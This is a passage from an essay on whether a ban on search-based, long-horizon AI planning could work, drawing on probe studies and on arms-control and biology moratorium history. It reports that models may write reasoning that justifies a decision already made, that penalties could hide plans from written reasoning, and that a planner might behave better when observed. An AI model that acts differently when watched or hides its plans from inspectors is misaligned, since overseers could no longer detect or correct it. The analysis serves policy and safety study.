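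Reasoning models can also make a choice before they write any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine. In some cases, the probe predicted correctly before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the model's activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often then wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

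*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than a classifier that read only the text. At the end, the probe was almost always right, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the activations may by then contain information copied from the written explanation.

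Inspectors can get different results depending on whether they examine a model before or after it reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a probe correctly predicted an agent's next action 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. The agent's longer route, however, was easier to recover before the reasoning, so an inspector who looked only afterwards could miss the evidence most relevant to a ban on long-horizon planning.

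Written reasoning may be a better guide to long plans than to quick decisions. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), models are unlikely to work out their whole chain of reasoning before they start to write. If internal plans remain short, a model that plans for months will have to keep the plan somewhere, probably in its written reasoning or stored notes, where inspectors could read it. The loan experiment with nationality suggests that this advantage could disappear if developers penalised models for mentioning such plans.

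### Does learned planning defeat the ban?

One condition in the 2022 exchange was that planning must not return through systems that learn to plan on their own. Taken literally, that condition has already failed, because the Sokoban agent learned to plan with no search in its design or training.

The agreement under discussion needs a weaker condition, that capable planning over weeks or months does not arise unnoticed. Nothing found so far inside a language model comes close to such planning. The clearest examples involve planning a word or a rhyme, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

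But these abilities grow with model size, and the models in the rhyme studies are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why reinforcement learning might make the abilities develop faster. When a model learns by predicting existing text, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model failed to prepare for it. A model that learns from the results of its own output must continue from whatever it has already written, so planning helps it more. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and on increasingly long tasks.

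Restricting that training is more practical than trying to prove that a finished model contains no plans. Inspectors can check the reward code and training logs, then use probes and altered activations to investigate models that already look suspicious. An agreement can therefore still work despite learned planning if it limits the training most likely to produce it. The exception is the case raised with the draft clause, in which a network trained only on short tasks still learns to weigh distant results. No study described here has found such a network, but an inspection with today's tools could easily miss one.

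## Weapons that states agreed not to build

Governments negotiating arms treaties have faced many of the problems that a ban on search-based planning would raise. They have had to distinguish banned weapons from similar permitted equipment, and to trust rivals whose laboratories they could not enter. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same year, limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002.

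### Lasers designed to blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and even a rangefinder can injure an eye. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Governments took more interest in 1995, when the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one. The American device was officially for jamming optical sights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

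The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding laser with a second function. Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said the word covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The Red Cross urged delegates to write that meaning into the text, and the delegates added "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

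Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent also depends on the word "designed", and a similar addition would improve it. A company could then not exempt a planner by pointing out that the system also writes emails. The definition would still not cover planning that training produced unintentionally.

Other parts of the protocol are looser. It exempts blinding that is incidental to a laser's legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. But a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding can't be called incidental, though the text doesn't settle the point.

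The delegates also set a numerical threshold for blindness, a visual acuity below 20/200. An eye specialist had told them that this scale measures blurring, as in cataracts, whereas lasers destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a figure so that they could establish violations, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The 30-day limit in the draft clause is similarly easy to state but only loosely related to the danger.

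It is hard to tell how much the United States gave up. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed any protocol, saying that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed the humanitarian benefits, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch (1995), which campaigned for the ban, reports that the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser on 31 August. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the weapon.

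The Army had spent $23 million on the blinding laser gun and planned to spend another $17 million. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesman, the weapon had little real value and its backpack left the soldier unable to carry anything else. John Gresham, cited in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, blamed public stigma for the cancellation. The weapon's flaws and the stigma probably both mattered, since protest has more effect on a weapon that is also clumsy.

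The protocol has no inspectors. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use, but four objected that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Delegates also ran out of time for an Austrian proposal that would merely have required parties to consult each other about problems. The final text bans using these weapons and transferring them to others, but it does not ban making or studying them.

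The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons took effect on 30 July 1998. That week Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the Pentagon, having cancelled several blinding lasers, seemed to be modifying some of them into "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Whether a laser dazzles or blinds often depends mainly on distance. Drollette (2014), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that a laser bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can permanently damage eyes at 50. If a beam widens in proportion to the distance it travels, its light is 36 times as intense at 50 metres as at 300. One model has a radar that turns off the beam when someone comes within 41 metres. British and American soldiers have used dazzlers in Afghanistan.

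Violations are also hard to prove. *Blinding weapons*, a page on a laser safety website, reports that Ukraine had accused Russian-led forces of seven attacks with blinding lasers by October 2018, but that at least five of the injured soldiers had almost fully recovered. Even a permanent injury would not prove a breach, because whether the protocol bans a laser depends on what it was designed to do. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* concludes that ordinary rangefinders probably explain similar reports from Afghanistan in the 1980s.

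No government has admitted using a laser to blind people since the protocol took effect, and the United States did cancel laser programs. A ban on systems "designed" for long-term planning might similarly stop companies from openly selling products for that purpose. If the laser case is a guide, though, companies would soon sell very similar products under another description.

### Germs without a peaceful use

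The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty bans germs and toxins whose kind or quantity has no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore grow a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tonnes of it to fill bombs. The draft clause on search likewise permits or forbids the same model depending on its use.

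The United States gave up little that it still wanted. President Nixon had ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, saying that the weapons' effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Soviet leaders made the opposite choice at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates their secret decision to between 1969 and 1971. They wanted to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists promoted military uses of genetic engineering to bring the technique into the country.

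The Soviet leaders may also have thought that the Americans were cheating. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In the payoff model, a party that believes the other is cheating has no reason to comply, even if it would prefer mutual restraint.

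The programme included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. One branch, code-named Ferment, developed weapons against people, and another, Ekology, developed weapons against animals and crops. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and they learned some of what they knew from military scientists in unguarded moments.

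The first strong hint that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to inspect the plant. The convention lets a state complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation there.

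The programme's scale became clear only when people who had worked in it talked. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek defected in 1992 and gave more details. That year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop.

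Biopreparat's secrecy shows the risk of relying too much on whistleblowers. It had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If it had 1,000 throughout the 17 years from 1972 to 1989, then for an even chance that none would defect, each could have had only about a one in 25,000 chance of defecting in any year. The 5% chance assumed earlier for each member of a secret search project may be reasonable for a company whose staff can resign and speak to journalists, but it is far too high for a state that controls where its scientists live and travel.

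Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have denied that the programme was offensive. Zilinskas thinks parts of it may survive, and outsiders cannot rule this out because Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to them. The convention now binds 189 countries (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026) but still has no inspectorate. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the convention's members that it provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

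The convention's wording has held up well. It covered genetically engineered germs without an amendment, although the technique barely existed when the negotiators wrote it. A list of banned species would have needed constant revision. The convention may also have discouraged other countries from building the weapons. *Differential Technology Development* says a strong taboo has apparently limited their spread. But neither the wording nor the taboo stopped the signatory that most wanted them. A ban on search that defined its target equally well would be easier to break in secret than the convention, because a search program can run on a few chips.

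### Missile defences and the way states tested them

The 1972 ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because they could make nuclear war more likely. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack first, expecting to survive the weakened reply. Its rival would build more missiles to deter such an attack. Neither side gave up much at the time by forgoing a nationwide defence, since an attacker could usually add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota, which Congress voted to close in 1975, soon after it became operational.

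The ABM Treaty combined limits on numbers with tests of purpose and behaviour. An interceptor counted as an ABM missile if its owner had built it for that role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The parties also promised not to give other missiles and radars the ability to stop long-range missiles, and not to test them against such missiles. Without this promise, either side could have gradually turned its air defences into missile defences. A ban on search needs a similar provision to prevent customers from turning a permitted chatbot into a long-term planner by adding a grader.

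Both sides checked compliance with their own satellites and radars, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. A rule about tests suited this method because missile tests are easy to see from outside and no general would rely on an untested missile defence. In the 1970s the United States complained that the Soviet Union was operating an air-defence radar during missile tests. The Soviet Union stopped, and in 1978 the two governments privately agreed on a more precise definition of "tested in an ABM mode".

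The satellites also revealed a serious breach. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

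New technology caused a longer dispute. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers in space. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems, but it described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, the parties had agreed to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles".

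In October 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the treaty's definition covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space, and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy them. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading. Supporters of the stricter reading pointed to the word "currently" in the definition, which suggested that its list of equipment only described the technology of the day. They held that the ban on space-based systems covered every technology, and that the separate statement dealt with new kinds of fixed, land-based systems.

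Senator Sam Nunn studied the record and concluded that the Senate had approved the stricter reading. Congress restricted money for tests that would violate that reading, and the administration followed it in practice while insisting that it was not obliged to. President Clinton formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

A ban on search could easily lead to the same argument if it named only tree search and best-of-N sampling. The draft clause also covers written reasoning and trained networks, but its drafters should record that the methods it lists are examples and that the rule covers others.

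The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles but allowed defences against shorter-range ones, which the Americans wanted by the 1990s. They and the Russians therefore had to agree on how to distinguish the two. In 1997 negotiators agreed to permit interceptors that flew at up to 3 kilometres a second, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. This ruled out tests against warheads from intercontinental missiles, which travel at about 7 kilometres a second. Clinton never sent the agreement to the Senate, and it never took effect.

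In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that it prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended in June 2002. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, a nuclear warhead treaty that had never come into force. The United States had plainly judged that it could bear such mild retaliation.

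The treaty had lasted 30 years, partly because each side could see the tests that would have revealed a breach. A developer can test a planner inside a data centre without anyone outside seeing it, so a ban on search would need observers in the building if it relied on demonstrated ability. The Americans gave up little by holding back when missile defence looked hopeless, and they left the treaty once they wanted even a limited defence badly enough.

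### Was it restraint, or did nobody want the thing?

Three well-known treaties may not show how often states hold back from building weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the academic site Verfassungsblog, that restraint is more common than it looks. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but weapons that nobody built get little mention or leave no public record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Maas estimates that governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Other examples include radioactive dust weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller.

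One reader objected that many such projects might have stopped because they were impractical or unattractive. Maas had attributed the early decline of electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. The reader thought weak batteries were a far more plausible cause, since the energy batteries store per unit of weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the causes overlap, because people associated electric cars with women partly because the cars made shorter trips and did not need cranking by hand.

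Estimates of how often states showed restraint can be too low because historians don't know about some unbuilt technologies, or too high because some unbuilt technologies could never have worked. Suppose governments considered 40 dangerous technologies and built 20, and historians know about all of those 20 but only five of the rest. Restraint then appears in five of 25 cases, or 20%, although half the technologies went unbuilt. But if 15 of the 20 unbuilt technologies could never have worked, only five of the 25 workable ones were cases of restraint, which is again 20%. Finding more unbuilt technologies therefore does little to improve the estimate unless historians also know why nobody built them.

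A case is good evidence of restraint only if the technology was feasible at the time, someone capable of building it wanted it, and a decision stopped it when it would otherwise have gone ahead. Human cloning fails the second condition, since Sandberg attributes the success of the bans to very low demand. Military weather control, which a 1977 convention forbids, may not meet the first, because the methods tried in the Vietnam War were limited and unreliable.

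The answers should rest mainly on evidence from before the decision, because officials who have just cancelled a weapon have a reason to call it useless, as the Pentagon's spokesman did with the rifle-mounted laser. The contract for fifty prototypes, approved five weeks before the cancellation, is better evidence of what the Army wanted. The table separates cases where the answers differ between the two sides or between the two sizes of missile defence.

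| Treaty and technology | Feasible? | Did a capable actor want it? | Did a decision stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser protocol: blinding lasers | Yes | Yes, but not strongly | Largely, though dazzlers continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention: American weapons | Yes | Less by 1969 | Yes, before the treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention: Soviet weapons | Yes | Yes, strongly | No |
| ABM Treaty: small nationwide defence | Probably, by the 1990s | Yes | Yes, until 2002 |
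| ABM Treaty: defence against a large attack | No | Yes | Technical limits would have stopped it anyway |

Events after 2002 support the last two rows. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend the whole country against a small attack. That was fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, although the treaty had forbidden defending the whole country. Nobody built a defence that could stop a full Russian attack.

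The best evidence of restraint comes from blinding lasers and small missile defences. But the Americans had only a moderate interest in blinding lasers, and restraint on missile defences ended when American interest grew. The clearest failure is the Soviet germ programme, where demand was strongest and inspection weakest. In none of these cases did states that badly wanted a weapon give it up for long when they could not check on one another.

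Companies adopted reasoning models quickly, so a capable long-horizon planner would probably be in great demand if developers could build one. Maas himself warns that AI lacks some features that have helped restrain other technologies, such as control by a single institution or a long development period with nothing profitable to sell.

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy. Code that adds search to a model is just as easy to copy, so limits on training, which needs large data centres, would probably work better than a ban on adding search to existing models.

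## Research that scientists agreed not to do

Scientists have sometimes stopped a line of research before any government told them to. They can act early because the people who agree to stop may be the only ones able to do the work. Molecular biologists successfully paused some experiments in 1974, but their norms did not prevent the birth of gene-edited children in 2018. Since 2024 they have been trying to stop anyone from creating a bacterium from mirror-image molecules.

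### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow this "recombinant DNA" in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 eleven leading scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. Berg had already put off such an experiment of his own.

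No one is known to have broken the pause, which was fairly limited. It left most research unaffected and was due to last only until a conference the following February. Probably no more than a few dozen laboratories had the skills to do the paused experiments, and several of the best were run by people who had signed the letter. Nearly all the laboratories relied on public grants, so a researcher who ignored the request risked losing funding as well as colleagues' respect. Nobody had a product to sell yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million.

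About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says participants began to set guidelines only when lawyers mentioned liability. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume with safeguards that matched the risk.

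The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules in June 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria. For one grade of these bacteria, researchers had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside laboratory conditions. The NIH banned only a few experiments outright.

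The US National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. One reason was new evidence from government scientists, who had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria infected far fewer mice than the virus itself did.

Commercial interest was also growing. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. The NIH rules applied only to institutions that took NIH funding, and Genentech's team used synthetic DNA, which the rules did not yet cover. A Harvard team that copied DNA from human cells, by contrast, had to fly to a P4 laboratory in Britain to continue its work.

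The rules relied on colleagues to notice violations. In 1977, a journalist at *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco had used a DNA carrier months earlier, before the NIH had approved it. The researchers said they had destroyed the resulting bacteria.

### Heritable genome editing

If a scientist edits the DNA of a human embryo, the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such work cheap after 2012. In 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a halt to such editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). That December an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Many countries prohibited the practice by law. China had ministry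 rules against it, but no specific criminal penalty.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos anyway, trying to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. *MIT Technology Review* made the experiment public on 25 November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, after finding an entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press reported the births within hours, and He Jiankui posted videos about them. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected in private, but none had made the plans public.

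In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China has since made implanting edited embryos a separate crime. No journal published the results of his embryo-editing experiment, and *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an essay on ethics in which he had not disclosed it.

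Few people tried to follow him. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019 but did not go ahead after the health ministry called them premature. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced a birth, although investors had put about $30 million that year into Preventive, an American company studying whether embryo editing can be made safe.

The norm against creating gene-edited babies could do little to prevent the first breach. Hundreds of fertility clinics could probably have done the work with a molecular biologist's help, and the materials cost so little that funders could not stop it by refusing money. He Jiankui could be punished because he wanted recognition and was always going to announce what he had done. A company that secretly uses a planner to make money has no such reason to reveal it.

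### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are either left-handed or right-handed. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, describe two main dangers. Immune systems might fail to recognise the bacterium, leaving people, animals and crops open to infection, and the predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

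Chemists raised this possibility in 1992, when others made the first mirror protein, but this had little effect on research. According to Ornes, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in 2019 to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among the favourites. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells. John Glass, who attended the meeting, recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

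Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies biosecurity, raised the alarm from outside the field. He began reading about the risks with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. Over the next two years, a growing group tried to show that the danger was not real.

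In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The J. Craig Venter Institute acknowledged that several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria. The scientists asked colleagues not to create the organisms unless there was compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and urged funders to say they would not fund such work, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024).

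Some funders have refused to fund the creation of mirror life, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, which announced its refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its list of topics with a risk of misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but no major scientific body had imposed one as of February 2026 (Ireland, 2026).

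The strongest measure so far is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous and, in a footnote, for the creation of mirror organisms. Violators and their institutions can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Universities that take federal money for biology must also report dangerous work that others pay for. But the policy does not ban privately funded research, since a ban would take further legislation, and it only suggests that journals consider reviewing risky papers more strictly.

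### Where to stop

Scientists agree more about mirror bacteria than about the research that might lead to them. Their main dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who once worked on mirror cells, would stop before building one because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks a mirror ribosome could produce useful medicines and is still far from a living organism.

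Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues for stopping mirror-life research early, because someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe probably couldn't do all the research alone but might manage the last few steps if legitimate laboratories had done the rest. Other proposals would control supplies. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* describes one that would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a large part of a genome. NTI's *Risky Business* suggests that sellers of specialised enzymes and reagents screen their customers.

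Related research continues. In July 2026, Adamala's own team announced synthetic cells of ordinary handedness that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026). Making mirror life would require both a method for building such cells and a full set of mirror components.

Some scientists doubt the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Ireland cites computer simulations suggesting that few antibiotics would. Laboratories can study both questions without making a mirror organism, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such experiments.

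### How much the mirror-life case proves

In October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria, and Think Global Health reported that all such work had stopped as far as its contributors knew. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that some scientists may pursue it despite the warnings.

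These scientists have given up little so far by holding back. Cuéllar and colleagues see few benefits in mirror bacteria, since chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicines without them. Nobody can build the organism yet, and Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it is perhaps ten to 30 years away. Mirror life is therefore not yet a clear case of restraint by the test applied to arms treaties, which requires that a technology was feasible and wanted, and that a decision stopped it.

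Funders have the most power to stop research when few of them can afford it. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might bring mirror bacteria closer, and warn that researchers refused by one funder may find another. Suppose each funder independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 12% if 20 funders can afford the project, but 73% if only three can.

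Kalra, Crawford and colleagues recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. In the payoff model, this promise makes sense when a second cheater adds danger and gains little. A country could not protect itself from a rival's mirror bacterium by making its own. But a company whose rival secretly uses search may win back customers by using it too.

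### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for valuable technologies that people had avoided or delayed. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined three. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) drew lessons from these cases.

Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists have nevertheless blocked even small experiments. In nuclear power, safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethics boards rarely approve them.

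Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without regulators' permission would risk its reputation and perhaps its survival. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and left builders with fewer chances to learn how to cut costs.

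Scientists have the most influence while a field is young, but a norm that depends on a few respected people can change quickly. After Paul Crutzen, a leading climate scientist, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted to do this research. A cooler planet or an earlier vaccine would benefit everyone, but whoever paid for it might have earned little of the total benefit. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about a technology whose owner can keep the profits, as AI companies expect to. In 2023 Korzekwa gave the example of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, at least ten times the sum that might speed up work on mirror bacteria.

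He also points out that partial success may not be enough for AI. Regulation that prevents nine out of ten nuclear plants prevents roughly nine-tenths of the waste, but if it prevents nine out of ten dangerous planning systems, the remaining one may still cause a catastrophe.

### What might work for planning systems

Developers of planning systems face less favourable conditions than the biologists did.

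| Research | Groups able to do it | Money at stake | How a breach might come to light | Power of funders and journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Probably a few dozen | Little at first | Colleagues talk | Strong, since most work relied on grants |
| Heritable editing, 2018 | Probably hundreds | Little at first | Trial records, a birth or the researcher's own announcement | Weak before the experiment, stronger afterwards |
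| Mirror life, 2026 | None yet | High costs and few expected products | Suppliers or colleagues notice, but there are few early signs | Strong, except over private money |
| Adding search to a model, 2026 | Anyone with a capable model | Large and immediate profits | Staff or inspectors with access to the code | Weak, since companies pay for the work and need not publish it |

A small group of developers can no longer prevent search by agreeing early not to build it, because the methods are published and anyone can download a reasoning model to use with them. A small group might still be able to agree not to train the most capable long-horizon planners. That training takes far more computation, and the number of developers who can afford it is closer to the number of laboratories Berg had to persuade. But Berg asked those laboratories to postpone a few experiments for seven months, whereas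 an AI company might have to give up its most profitable product for years.

Funders probably could not stop this work directly by refusing to pay for it, because the companies have their own income and investors who want a return. The few companies that make or rent out chips are a better target. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so a refusal to supply them could have much the same effect as a funder's refusal in biology, though it would do little to stop a search program that runs on eight chips.

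Journals have even less influence over AI companies. Academic biologists need publications to advance their careers, but an AI company can profit from a method without publishing it. Professional disapproval might still make staff less willing to work on a forbidden planning system, though high salaries and the careers they have already built in the field would give them reasons to continue.

Graded permission looks the most promising. Under the American biology policy of July 2026, research that might fall under the ban goes to an independent board, which should normally advise within 90 days. A similar board could review AI projects as they approached a limit on training or planning horizon, while routine work continued. It could relax the limits as evidence accumulated, as the NIH did after Asilomar and as Michael Cohen wants for the ban on planners.

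The board would need different evidence from the NIH, which could rely on tests of weakened bacteria because bacteria do not change their behavior when observed. A capable planner might behave better when observed, so the board could not relax a limit merely because systems below that limit had behaved well.

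## An agreement among companies: pledges, competition law and national rules

Paul Berg and his colleagues paused their experiments by publishing a letter, and no law prohibited this. AI companies compete for customers, so an agreement between them not to build a product may be illegal. They can instead make promises separately, or ask a government to impose the same rule on all of them.

### Four ways to bind a company

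| Commitment | Who must sign | What happens to a company that breaks it | Outsiders and late entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | One company | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit for deception | Free to build the product |
| Conditional pledge ("we stop if the others stop") | One company makes the offer and its rivals match it | The others start again | Any strong competitor can prevent the pause or end it |
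| Joint commitment | Every company whose restraint matters to the others | Whatever the text provides, which may be nothing | Free to build the product unless they join |
| National law | Nobody | Fines, court orders or prosecution | Bound if they work or sell in the country |

A company can abandon a unilateral pledge whenever it likes. American law mainly punishes dishonesty about such pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken promise to customers as deception, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them. A company that openly withdraws its pledge before building a system that plans by search has not deceived its customers or shareholders.

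A conditional pledge, in which a company agrees to stop using search only if its rival does, protects the company against a rival that openly refuses. In the payoff model, a company that keeps using search until its rival stops gets at least 1 point, while one that complies while its rival cheats gets 0. The pledge does not protect against a rival that agrees to stop and then uses search in secret, because that rival still gets 5 points.

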